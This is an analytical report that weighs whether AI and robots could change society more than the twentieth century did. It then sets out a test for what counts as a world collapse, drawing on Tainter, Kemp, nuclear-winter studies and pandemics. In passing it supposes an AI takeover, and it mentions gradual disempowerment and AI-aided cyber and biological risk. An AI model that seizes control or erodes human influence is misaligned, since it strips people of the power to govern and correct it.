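Gordon expects AI to continue this pattern. In March 2025 he told Marketplace that "it's not going to be a revolution", and that smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 360*, he argued that ChatGPT would have little effect on people who work in mines, farms and factories, because they make objects rather than text or pictures. That is a good argument about online AI, but it doesn't apply to AI robots, whose purpose is to make and move objects.

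Gordon is right that some changes, such as getting a first toilet, can happen only once, but other changes just as deep could still follow. Someone in 1870 could have made the same argument about the move from hunting to farming, just before the changes Gordon describes.

### What AI could change for the first time

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay by a blogger who usually thinks people overestimate AI's near-term effects, gives a reason to expect new changes of this kind. Earlier inventions suited only some uses, so people whose jobs disappeared could move to work that machines couldn't do. AI may become the first technology more adaptable than people, and could then learn the new work before they did. According to the essay, there is a strong chance that AI this adaptable, and robots of similar ability, will exist within 50 years.

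In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that AI has become more capable but not more adaptable. When GPT-4o turned handwritten documents into gibberish, the reader's father could not teach it to improve and had to wait for Gemini 3. The objection is fair, but retraining a middle-aged accountant as a nurse takes much longer than waiting for a new model.

Three possible changes could each happen only once, as the arrival of running water did: an end to the need to work, much longer lives, and living alongside minds that are not human. AI could also lead to inventions that nobody has thought of. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence that generative AI helps people invent, as the microscope did. If so, Gordon's question should compare the toilet with whatever researchers discover using AI, not with the chatbot itself.

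| Area | Change during the twentieth century | Change from AI by late 2026 | What proponents expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Far fewer farm workers, shorter hours, retirement | Less hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Nobody needs a job to survive |
| Household and care | Running water, electricity, appliances | Agents that shop; hardly any physical help | Robots that do the housework |
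| Schooling | Teenagers in school instead of at work | Chatbots that do homework; bans in large districts | A personal tutor for everyone |
| Companionship and culture | Radio, cinema, television | Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion | AI confidants, and fiction written for one reader |
| Health | Far fewer child deaths, antibiotics | Faster research, but no visible rise in life expectancy | Much longer lives |
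| War | Nuclear weapons | AI that finds unknown flaws in software | Weapons that change faster than governments can respond |
| Political power | End of the European empires, votes for women | Disputes over AI, but no comparable shift in who governs | Machines taking most decisions in the economy |

### Work and the home

In 1870 working-class Americans in cities worked ten hours a day, six days a week, and male heads of households worked until they became disabled or died. By the end of the 1930s, the usual week had fallen from 60 hours to 40. Gordon attributes this partly to people choosing more leisure as they grew richer, and partly to unions and the labour laws of President Roosevelt's New Deal.

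The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that a 15-hour week would be possible by 2030. Rich countries are nowhere near that, and cutting 40 hours to 15 would be a much larger change than cutting 60 to 40. The investor Vinod Khosla has made a bolder forecast for AI, that nobody will need to work to survive by 2040. ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), a sceptical reply to such forecasts, quotes him.

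The same fall in working hours could be a disaster or a great improvement, depending on how society shared the work and the income. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone involve the same total hours of work. A three-day week would cut hours by 40%, while the fall from 60 hours to 40 cut them by a third. Output could be identical in both of Tabarrok's cases, so GDP would not show which had happened.

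The essay collection *Work Quake, by Hutson, Downes and colleagues*, contains conflicting forecasts of how people would cope. James Hutson, who runs a university AI programme, expects widespread unemployment by about 2030 unless governments pay for income support and retraining on the scale of their response to COVID-19. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council expects people to adapt easily, with the remaining workers caring for people, servicing machines, or trying out new experiences for others to follow. Neither forecast has much support in the employment figures so far, which show a gap among young workers but no widespread loss of jobs.

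Unpaid work may matter as much to daily life as paid work. *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot* (English, 2026) argues that the inventions that helped ordinary people most took over unpaid work, and that another such invention is overdue. Gordon likewise credits piped water and appliances with freeing women from long hours of scrubbing, sewing and baking, which made it easier for them to take paid jobs.

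Online AI now does some household planning and shopping. In October 2026 Fortune reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people had used Muse, Meta's personal agent. They bought so much with it that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe for higher credit limits.

In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes asking AI what to feed his baby, how having children had changed his marriage, and how to encourage a toddler to read. In August 2025, AI persuaded him to go back to therapy. In a May 2026 lecture, he predicted that AI would be running some parts of his life by that November, and that two-legged robots would begin useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028.

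AI can give parents useful advice on feeding a baby, but somebody still has to cook the food, spoon it in and wash the bib. Few humanoid robots do ordinary jobs yet, so AI has barely changed the physical housework that Gordon describes, and it can't until robots are cheap and safe enough for homes with children.

### Schools

Over the special century, American teenagers moved from work to school. More than half of teenage boys had jobs in 1870. AI has so far changed how pupils do their schoolwork, and some governments have tried to stop that change.

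Los Angeles and New York, the two largest American school districts, banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022. Both began to relax their bans the following year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In September 2026 both imposed new restrictions. New York's moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI covers nearly 600,000 children, or two thirds of enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). Parents complained that schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology (Walker, 2026, *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*).

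Research on AI in schools gives some support to both sides. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues searched more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Pupils did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. AI tutors that explained each step looked more promising than chatbots that gave the answer. According to AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the number of papers with strong causal evidence had risen to 52 by November, and five of the new ones studied pupils in American schools.

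In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) writes that reading more than 75 studies made him somewhat more optimistic about AI. The few good studies available in January had shown that AI without rules or guardrails harmed learning. Design and setting seem to matter a great deal. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that one AI tutor may have helped struggling middle schoolers with maths, while another lowered college students' grades.

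Clark expects to have learned an entirely new skill from an AI tutor by April 2028. But he is an adult who wants to learn, and a bored thirteen-year-old is harder to teach. Even excellent AI tutors would change school less than the twentieth century did, when school became the main occupation of a whole age group. A change that deep would come only if young people stopped needing qualifications because there were no jobs to qualify for.

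### Companionship and culture

Online AI has changed companionship faster than any other part of private life. In a national survey, about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Living with AI Companions*, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. This doesn't show that the chatbots caused these differences, because people with less company may turn to them more. The study also lost nearly two thirds of its participants.

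A trial that blocked access to AI assistants provides better evidence of causation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or one day.

Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small effect, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

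Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without it they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. AI may therefore reduce human contact even among people who never treat it as a friend. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, and the trial found no significant change in mood or general well-being.

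AI companions may also be less addictive than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. The word games were more habit-forming.

Clark expects that by November 2027 he will read more science fiction written for him by AI than ordinary science fiction. Television gave millions of people the same programmes to talk about the next day, whereas fiction made for one reader would give people less in common to discuss. This might change culture a good deal, even though the fiction would cost almost nothing.

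### Health and war

American life expectancy rose by 27 years during Gordon's special century. An equal gain now would take it from about 79 to 106. Nearly all of that gain would have to come from old people living longer, since few children die now. It would change careers, inheritance and retirement as well as health.

AI's contribution to medicine is still mostly in the laboratory. Even if biology advances as rapidly as Amodei expects, new treatments would have to go through human trials. MacAskill told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an ideal study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. The benefit of an anti-ageing drug might become clear sooner if it quickly lowered death rates among old people, but doctors would have to watch much longer for late side effects. Longer lives are perhaps the clearest case of a possible once-only change, but nobody has yet shown that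 AI can lengthen them.

Nuclear weapons changed war in 1945 more than any later weapon has. MacAskill worries about the speed of change. He imagines history running ten times faster than it did, with a nuclear close call every year.

AI could also give more people destructive power. Only a few governments have been able to build nuclear weapons. Clark points out that AI already finds unknown flaws in software, and argues that it gives individuals security skills that once required a state. He expected AI to be good enough at biology by November 2026 to advance science but also add to the risk of biological weapons.

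### Who holds political power

MacAskill's list of changes between 1925 and 2025 includes fascism, the rise and fall of communism, the end of the European empires and two waves of feminism. AI has not yet caused comparable changes. Elected governments and school boards can still refuse it, as New York has done.

MacAskill expects companies to hand decisions to AI much sooner than governments do, because governments have stricter rules on privacy and purchasing, and voters might not accept rule by machines. Power could then move from governments to companies without anybody voting for it. Clark expects more machines than people to be acting in the economy, and expects those machines to influence people far more than social media did.

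If the economy no longer needed workers, that would itself be a political change. American unions could help win the eight-hour day because employers needed their members. A strike by people whom machines have replaced would cost an employer nothing. Some researchers fear that people would slowly lose influence over the state in the same way, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

Joel Mokyr, a Nobel-winning economic historian who has long argued with Gordon about the future of invention, worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026). Those institutions would also have to decide how to treat AI systems if they came to have minds. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, imagines people living among trillions of AI beings and admits, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." No earlier society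 has faced that question, so answering it is a better candidate for a one-time change than anything AI has yet done in schools or homes.

### When growth and social change come apart

Gordon's figures show that economies can grow at similar rates while people's lives change by very different amounts. American output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920 and by 1.7% a year after 1970. Income per person also grew at nearly the same rate in both periods. Yet the first period brought electric light, cars and the beginnings of modern plumbing, while the second, by his account, brought mainly better entertainment and communications.

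A large social change can add little to output. Television drew many Americans away from cinemas in the late 1940s and early 1950s and let them watch distant events at home, but spending on it was always a small part of GDP. Contraception changed family life even more and cost even less. AI companions could also change daily life greatly while American growth stayed at 2%.

Economic statistics would also leave out most of the value of a household robot's work. Suppose a robot costs a family $3,000 a year and saves ten hours of housework a week. At $20 an hour, the family gains time worth about $10,400 a year, but GDP would include only the $3,000. If the family had previously paid a cleaner for those ten hours, GDP could fall.

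Output could also grow very fast while many people's lives changed little. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital, so a family living on wages might see little change at home. Gordon considers rising inequality the main obstacle to better living standards since 1970, and fast growth from AI could increase that inequality.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a scenario in which output is even more separate from daily life. In 2055 a company or country lands 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres, where they mine, build factories and copy themselves. They take no one's job, because no people have ever worked there. Their number doubles every year for a decade, then every six months, and reaches ten trillion by 2075.

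If statisticians counted all this as output, growth would be explosive, though people on Earth might not notice at first. According to the essay, they would notice eventually, because Ceres would also house ten trillion digital minds doing research, about a million times humanity's present research effort. Those minds' discoveries would change life on Earth only if the owners shared them and people could use them.

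## What would count as a collapse

The forecast that AI and robots will change society more than the twentieth century did makes an exception if society collapses first. The exception is reasonable, because nobody can build a robot economy in a ruined world. But if any disappointment can count as a collapse, no evidence could ever show the forecast to be wrong. Suppose that American incomes have only tripled a century from now. A supporter could call a banking crisis, a war or a ban on large AI models a collapse, and so avoid admitting that the forecast was wrong.

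The test for a collapse should be fixed in advance. It has to exclude ordinary trouble but include a nuclear war that killed a third of humanity, because a forecaster shouldn't be judged wrong if such a war prevented the predicted changes.

Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a collapse may be invisible until it is over, and that we may be living through a slow one now. This may be true, but without a test for collapse, anyone could claim at any time that one is happening.

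### Definitions of collapse

Many later writers start from the definition in Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). A society collapses when it rapidly loses a large part of an established level of social and political complexity. Signs include fewer specialised jobs, weaker central control, less trade, and less information passing between the capital and the provinces. "Rapidly" means within a few decades, and "established" means that the society had held that level, or been rising towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore did not count the end of the short-lived Carolingian Empire as a collapse. He called slower or milder losses "weakness and decline".

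In *Collapse* (2005), Diamond also counted population, defining a collapse as a drastic fall in population or complexity "over a considerable area, for an extended time". He excluded most conquests by a neighbour and the replacement of one ruling elite by another, and admitted that any line between a collapse and a milder decline is arbitrary.

Diamond's definition leaves room for argument about cases such as Ireland. In RealKM's *Collapse*, a summary of his book, Diamond writes that most people wouldn't use the word "collapse" for the American downturn of 2008 or for the "temporary" fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846 to 1851. But about a million of Ireland's 8.5 million people died, and at least another million emigrated. The population kept falling for decades, and the island still has fewer people than it had in 1841. By Diamond's own definition, that decline could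 easily count as drastic and long.

Kemp calls the fall of a government a state collapse, the Great Depression an economic collapse, and mass death a population collapse. He speaks of societal collapse only when all these systems break down together, quickly and lastingly. His glossary, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse*, mentions losses in "hierarchy, population density, and energy capture". Energy capture is the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and electricity.

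State collapse is much more common than societal collapse. Political scientists usually say a state has collapsed when it can no longer enforce its rules, control violence or collect taxes. By one count, this happened 17 times between 1960 and 2007, a period in which world income per person more than doubled. Life can even improve without a state. Kemp reports that a decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth were down by 30%, infant deaths by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%.

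Other definitions depend on what a society can do for its members. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* proposes that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, whether or not it has become simpler. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* uses a similar definition and explains that any such definition must specify what declines and the threshold below which basic functions fail.

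The most detailed conditions come from ecology. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, require four things:

- The society loses its identity, meaning the features that observers agreed beforehand made it what it was.
- It does so within about 25 years, or one human generation.
- The losses are substantial.
- They last for more than a generation.

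If a society recovers quickly, it did not collapse.

Researchers who study global catastrophes more often measure them by deaths. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists two thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Kemp and colleagues, sets the threshold at 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

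The lowest of these thresholds is far too low for judging a forecast about AI. COVID-19 killed well over 10 million people by most estimates of excess deaths, but the world economy, which shrank by about 3% in 2020, passed its old level in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in 2022.

A definition of collapse can also be too strict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about irreversible collapse, in which humanity permanently loses the capacity for a viable future. That definition suits a study of the worst possible outcomes, but a collapse that took society two centuries to recover from would also be a good reason for the forecast to fail. Nor could anybody confirm within a century that a loss was permanent.

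### Whether the Soviet Union collapsed

Most people would say that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The definitions disagree about it.

| Definition | Collapse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State collapse | Yes | The Soviet state ceased to exist |
| Tainter | Arguably | Central control ended and one country became fifteen, but most of them remained complex industrial societies |
| Diamond, 2005 | Probably not | Population did not fall drastically, and most of the region's complexity survived |
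| Kemp | No | The state and the planned economy failed, but cities, schools and power stations kept working |
| Cumming and Peterson | Depends | Yes for the communist superpower, no for industrial society in the region |
| Basic needs | Probably not | Hardship was severe, but most people still had food, water and shelter |
| 10% or 25% of humanity dead | No | Excess deaths were around 0.1% of the world's population |

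Diamond may have changed his view. In a later video, his working definition of collapse included a big fall in the standard of living over a large area for a long time. The Soviet case comes much closer to a collapse by that definition, because Russian output fell by about 40% and took some 17 years to recover.

The break-up also counts against one of Tainter's predictions. In 1988 he wrote that no nation could collapse alone any more, because a neighbour would absorb it or a great power would support it, and that the next collapse would therefore be global. Three years later the Soviet Union split up and nobody absorbed it, and Somalia went without a working central government for many years.

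Neither event stopped the world from growing richer or computers from improving. A forecast about AI worldwide, or in whichever country has the best technology, needs a worldwide test for collapse, because if the United States alone collapsed, another country would take the lead in technology.

### The disasters of the twentieth century

The twentieth century, the benchmark for social change in this report, was violent. The table gives rounded figures from the range historians and economists commonly cite. The death tolls are very uncertain, particularly for the influenza and the Chinese famine.

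| Disaster | Deaths | Share of humanity | Fall in output | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 15–22 million | about 1% | About a third in France and Germany | 5 to 10 years after the war |
| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million | 1–6% | Perhaps 6% in a typical country | A few years |
| Great Depression | No clear worldwide rise | | About 15% worldwide, 30% in the United States | About 10 years in the United States |
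| Second World War | 70–85 million | 3–4% | Half or more in Germany and Japan | About 10 years after the war |
| China's famine, 1959–61 | 15–55 million | 0.5–2% | About a quarter in China | About 5 years |
| End of the Soviet Union | A few million | around 0.1% | About 40% in Russia | About 17 years |

doc.surf's *Global catastrophic risk* puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 3 to 6% of the world's population, which would be roughly 50 to 110 million people. Some newer estimates are as low as 17 million. Even at the highest estimate, at least 94% of humanity survived, with its factories, farms and railways intact.

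The worst national losses were far deeper. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, yet it put the first satellite into orbit twelve years after the war ended. German and Japanese incomes passed their wartime peaks in the mid-1950s and kept rising.

World income per person rose 4.5-fold over the century, and American income nearly sixfold, despite both world wars, the influenza, the Depression, the famine and the Soviet break-up. A forecaster who says AI will bring a larger change therefore can't use disasters on that scale to excuse a failed forecast. If a disaster as bad as the Second World War counted as a collapse, the twentieth century would count as collapsed too, and we couldn't sensibly use it as a baseline for AI's effect.

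To count as an exception to the forecast, a collapse must therefore be worse for the world than any of these disasters. One country suffering what Germany or Russia did would not be enough.

### How much delay a fast forecast can absorb

Growth rates also support setting a high bar for what counts as a collapse. At 4% growth a year, income rises sevenfold in 50 years, so a forecaster who expects AI to bring 4% growth has 50 years to spare in a century. If a disaster in the first year cut incomes in half and they took 25 years to recover, 75 years of growth at 4% would still make people about 19 times as rich as before the disaster, so a ten-year slump can't explain why such a forecast failed.

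If growth is only 2.1% a year, the sevenfold rise takes 95 years, leaving about five years of the century to spare. A second Great Depression could use up those years and keep the change smaller than the twentieth century's. Because a depression is much milder than a collapse, that outcome would contradict the claim that only a collapse could prevent the larger change.

### A working test

The test below is this report's own. A disaster has to meet all four measures to count as a collapse of world society.

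| Measure | Threshold | Closest case in the twentieth century |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world affected | Countries with at least half of the world's people and half of its output each lose a tenth of their people or a quarter of their GDP per person | Second World War, probably short of half |
| Depth | Within 25 years, the disaster kills at least 10% of humanity or halves world GDP per person | Up to 6% dead in the influenza; output down about 15% in the Depression |
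| Duration | World GDP per person is still below its old peak after 25 years | About a decade or less for the world; 17 years in Russia |
| Ability to make AI | For at least ten years, the world makes less than a tenth of its former output of advanced chips and less than half of its former electricity, and nobody can build AI as capable as before | No comparable loss of the leading technology of the time |

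The first measure excludes a catastrophe in one region. Much of Europe and East Asia lost at least a quarter of its income during the Second World War, while American output rose by more than half. Undamaged factories could then supply the countries that had to rebuild.

Ten per cent of humanity is now about 830 million people, roughly ten times as many as the Second World War killed. The 10% threshold is above the highest estimate for any disaster in the twentieth century, and it matches the figure the Global Challenges Foundation uses. A 25% threshold would be hard to defend, because few people would object to calling a disaster a collapse if it killed 15% of humanity and met the other three measures. Only deaths from the disaster count, because low birth rates could shrink the population without destroying anything.

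If world income halved, the average country would suffer about as badly as Germany or Japan did after losing the Second World War. The loss would be more than three times the worldwide loss in the Depression. Either mass death or a halving of income counts as a collapse, because a war or pandemic could kill a great many people without halving income, and a failure of power grids and trade might halve income without mass death.

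The 25-year limit comes from Cumming and Peterson's time frame of one generation. It is longer than Russia's recovery took, and generous to anyone who expects fast growth. But a forecaster could claim the exception for 25 years before anybody could check it. To limit this, the exception could apply provisionally once the other three measures have been met for ten years, and lapse if world income passes its old peak before the 25 years are up.

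The last measure is the most specific to AI. Tainter's list of losses includes monumental architecture, which is irrelevant to this forecast. A badly damaged world that could still make chips, electricity and AI could continue the change, perhaps faster if workers were scarce. The threshold needs all three parts because one alone could fail without a collapse. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut supply enormously without halving the world's electricity. Losing half of today's electricity would only return the world to about the level of 2000, when society had not collapsed.

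In Kemp's terms, the Black Death was a population collapse but not a societal one, which shows why one measure shouldn't decide what counts as a collapse. According to doc.surf, it may have killed a third of Europeans and 10% of humanity, which would be enough to meet the threshold for depth. But kingdoms, towns and the Church survived, and English labourers' wages rose over the following century because workers had become scarce.

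None of the six twentieth-century disasters meets any of the thresholds for the world as a whole. The Second World War comes closest on the share of the world affected, the influenza on deaths, and the end of the Soviet Union on duration, though only within one region.

Other numbers would also be reasonable. A threshold of 8% or 12% of humanity would exclude the same six disasters, and so would a limit of 20 or 30 years. Diamond is right that the exact line is arbitrary, but an arbitrary line works for a forecast as long as nobody changes it afterwards. The four measures apply whatever causes the losses, although an AI takeover that left the factories running raises a separate problem.

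### Setbacks that are not collapses

Some events that people might describe as a collapse clearly fail the test:

- A stock market crash. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, while the internet kept spreading.
- The failure of an AI company. Competitors could buy its chips and hire its staff, and most of what its researchers knew would survive.
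- A recession. Cumming and Peterson note that more than 90% of rich countries saw their imports and exports fall by over 10% in the crash of 2008, but the world economy was growing again by 2010.
- A legal pause or ban. Governments that can enforce a ban on AI for decades are working very well, which is close to the opposite of a collapse.
- Slow progress. AI might stop improving, robots might stay clumsy, or companies might take fifty years to reorganise. Stagnation, one of Karnofsky's three possible futures, belongs here too.

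None of these would immediately prove the forecast wrong. A crash in 2030 would leave plenty of time for incomes to rise sevenfold. But if the change was still smaller than the twentieth century's at the deadline, the forecast would be wrong, even though the crash or the ban would help to explain why.

Supporters are most likely to dispute the case of a ban, because they could say they were forecasting what AI would do if governments allowed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly exempt an agreement to slow AI down, so a lasting ban wouldn't refute them, but it would refute the stronger claim that only a collapse can keep the change smaller than the twentieth century's.

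"Setback" is an uncomfortable word for some of the disasters that fall below the line. A pandemic that killed 5% of humanity would kill more than 400 million people, far more than any event in history, and would still not count as a collapse. The test is whether the event was large enough to explain why an economy with capable AI and robots failed to outdo a century that included two world wars, not how terrible the event was.

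The timing of the collapse also matters. Suppose American income has only doubled after 94 years, and a collapse follows. Income would have had to grow by about 24% a year over the remaining six years to reach the sevenfold rise. The forecast had almost certainly failed before the collapse, so the exception doesn't apply.

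## The case that collapse will cut the change short

AI and robots can transform an economy only while people, or the machines themselves, keep the farms, power stations and chip factories running. Those who expect a collapse think societies will become unable to do this before the transformation is complete, and that the race to build powerful technology makes such a collapse more likely. "Self-termination is most likely," Kemp told the Guardian in 2025 (quoted in Tangermann, *Rude Awakening*).

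In Kemp's account, states and companies compete for weapons, resources and status, and each fears falling behind, so none will stop while the others continue. If these races go on long enough, one of them ends in nuclear war or something worse. A researcher in 1950 would have worried only about nuclear weapons, but Kemp's colleagues now also study engineered pandemics, climate change and AI. Globalisation has joined the world into one vulnerable system, so the next collapse could be global and irreversible, according to *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's summary of one of his talks. Most people alive today could not grow their own food after a collapse, which Roman peasants could still do when the empire fell.

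A collapse would keep the change smaller than the twentieth century's only if it came before AI had transformed the economy. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace, it may have to come within a decade or two. If growth rises only to 4%, it would have to come within about fifty years. Kemp gives no date. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that the world is probably heading for a decline but has not yet passed the edge.

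### Tainter and the rising cost of solving problems

Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, argues that societies usually respond to an enemy or a shortage by adding something, such as another layer of officials, a larger army or a new kind of specialist. He calls these additions complexity and accepts that they usually work. But each one takes labour, money and energy to maintain, and people start with the solutions that need the least of these, so later additions need more and achieve less.

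Tainter illustrates this with a 1924 Soviet estimate that the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5% a year, the third by 8%, and the next three by only 4 or 5% a year. Each year still brought a gain. A society is in danger when further additions take more resources than they return, because it then uses its reserves just to maintain itself and has little left for the next invasion or bad harvest.

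Rome is his main example. Conquest was most profitable at first, when the Romans seized their neighbours' accumulated wealth. Afterwards they had to pay for governing and defending the provinces out of each year's harvest. In AD 64 Nero cut the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93% to help pay for a war and for rebuilding Rome after the great fire, and within two centuries his successors had made the coin worthless. Between 235 and 284 the empire went through 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine then doubled the army and enlarged the government, which saved the empire but required taxes so heavy that peasants abandoned their land. In 476 Germanic troops whom the government could not pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

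The modern evidence is mixed. Tainter divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and found that the ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But the ratio falls whenever that share grows faster than life expectancy, which was never likely to double. It is also an average, so it doesn't show what each additional dollar achieved. Patents are better evidence. According to Utah State University, Tainter and colleagues examined three million patents and found that research teams have grown greatly since the mid-1970s while patents per inventor have fallen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply enough extra researchers to more than offset this decline.

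The main objection is that societies can endure falling returns for a very long time. Tainter himself wrote in 1988 that the Romans and the Maya had done so for centuries, and that the major powers of his own day could do so well into the future. His theory may explain why an old society is fragile, but it hardly helps to predict whether a collapse will come before 2050 or after 2300.

A state under strain can also avoid collapse by becoming simpler. After plague and invasion, the Byzantine Empire halved its soldiers' pay twice, then gave them land so that the army could support itself. Government, towns and education all shrank, but the empire survived and nearly doubled its territory after 840. A modern state that simplified in this way might have to stop making advanced chips, which could end an AI boom even without a collapse.

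Western Europe's rulers instead paid for increasingly expensive wars with the produce of colonies, and later with coal and oil. Tainter attributes this partly to luck, because the new resources happened to be there. Cheap AI and robots could be a similar windfall if they made a complicated society cheaper to run, but they could add to its costs if rivals used them only to keep up with one another.

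### Kemp and the hollowing out of states

Kemp puts more of the blame on how people share power. He avoids the word "civilisation" and calls large, unequal societies "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In the interview with The Great Simplification, he described "diminishing returns on extraction".

In Kemp's account, collapse begins when wealth grows faster than wages. The rich use some of their wealth to buy political influence, which makes them richer. Eventually there are more rich and ambitious people than high offices, and they fight over the offices while ordinary people get poorer. Kemp takes this idea from Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin. Corruption spreads, and rulers work mines and fields harder and fight wars further away for smaller gains. The few people who make the decisions respond badly because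 they are protected from the growing trouble and profit from the way things are. A war, drought or disease then destroys a state that might once have survived it.

Kemp's evidence includes a database of more than 300 states over 5,000 years. The average state lasted 326 years, but the largest empires averaged only 155. A statistical study that Kemp co-wrote using the database found that states became more fragile for about their first 200 years and then stayed at high risk. He also cites research by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, which found that societies with more inclusive governments coped better with periods of climate change, such as the cooling of roughly 1°C in late antiquity. However, most of the states in the database ended without a societal collapse, so their lifespans are weak evidence about the kind of collapse Kemp warns about.

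Inequality may also have been too common to explain why some societies collapsed and others didn't. Kemp cites a study of 48 past societies, which found that their inequality was on average about three quarters of the highest level possible, at which one person takes everything that others don't need to survive. Rome's inequality was typical. Tainter objected to earlier theories of this kind because many historians considered the Roman elite corrupt by the first century BC, yet the western empire lasted until the fifth century AD.

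By Kemp's own rough figures, most modern countries are only a third to a half of the way to the maximum. His count of about 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic is better evidence of present danger.

Tainter and Kemp both explain weakness. Whether a weak society collapses also depends on what hits it.

### Nuclear war and the famine afterwards

Nuclear war could destroy even a healthy society within hours. The world has around 10,000 stockpiled warheads and has come close to nuclear war at least a dozen times, according to Kemp. Blast and radiation would kill people mainly in and around the targets, but hunger could spread everywhere. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and the resulting cold would ruin harvests even on continents where no bombs fell.

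Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled crops, fisheries and livestock after wars of different sizes. These are four of their six cases.

| War | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
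| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

If everyone without food died, the 250-weapon war would already kill more than a tenth of humanity, which is the threshold for deaths in this report's test for collapse. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in such a famine but not certain.

The amount of soot is the most disputed input. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires after a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Other climate scientists replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn. The US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found large uncertainties, including in how much would burn and how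 high the smoke would rise.

The damage that a given amount of soot would do to crops is less controversial. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated that world maize production would fall by 7% after the smallest war in the table and by 80% after the largest. Damage to the ozone layer could raise the larger loss to 87%.

A full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably stop AI. Nearly all advanced chips, and the machines that make them, come from the northern hemisphere, where the targets are and the cold after the war would be worst. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would leave the chip factories standing, but it would delay AI, perhaps by many years, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import much of their food.

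### Pandemics

The share of humanity that a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. A disease that infected half of humanity would have to kill one in five of those infected to reach the 10% threshold. COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. Smallpox killed about three in ten, but it spread slowly enough for health workers to vaccinate the people around outbreaks and eventually eradicate it.

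A natural disease could spread widely and have a high death rate, as plague did in the sixth century, when it killed between a quarter and a third of the people around the Mediterranean. Modern medicine makes a repeat less likely, though air travel would give doctors less time to respond. An engineered disease is a greater worry because its makers could aim for a combination that evolution rarely produces, and might release it in several places at once.

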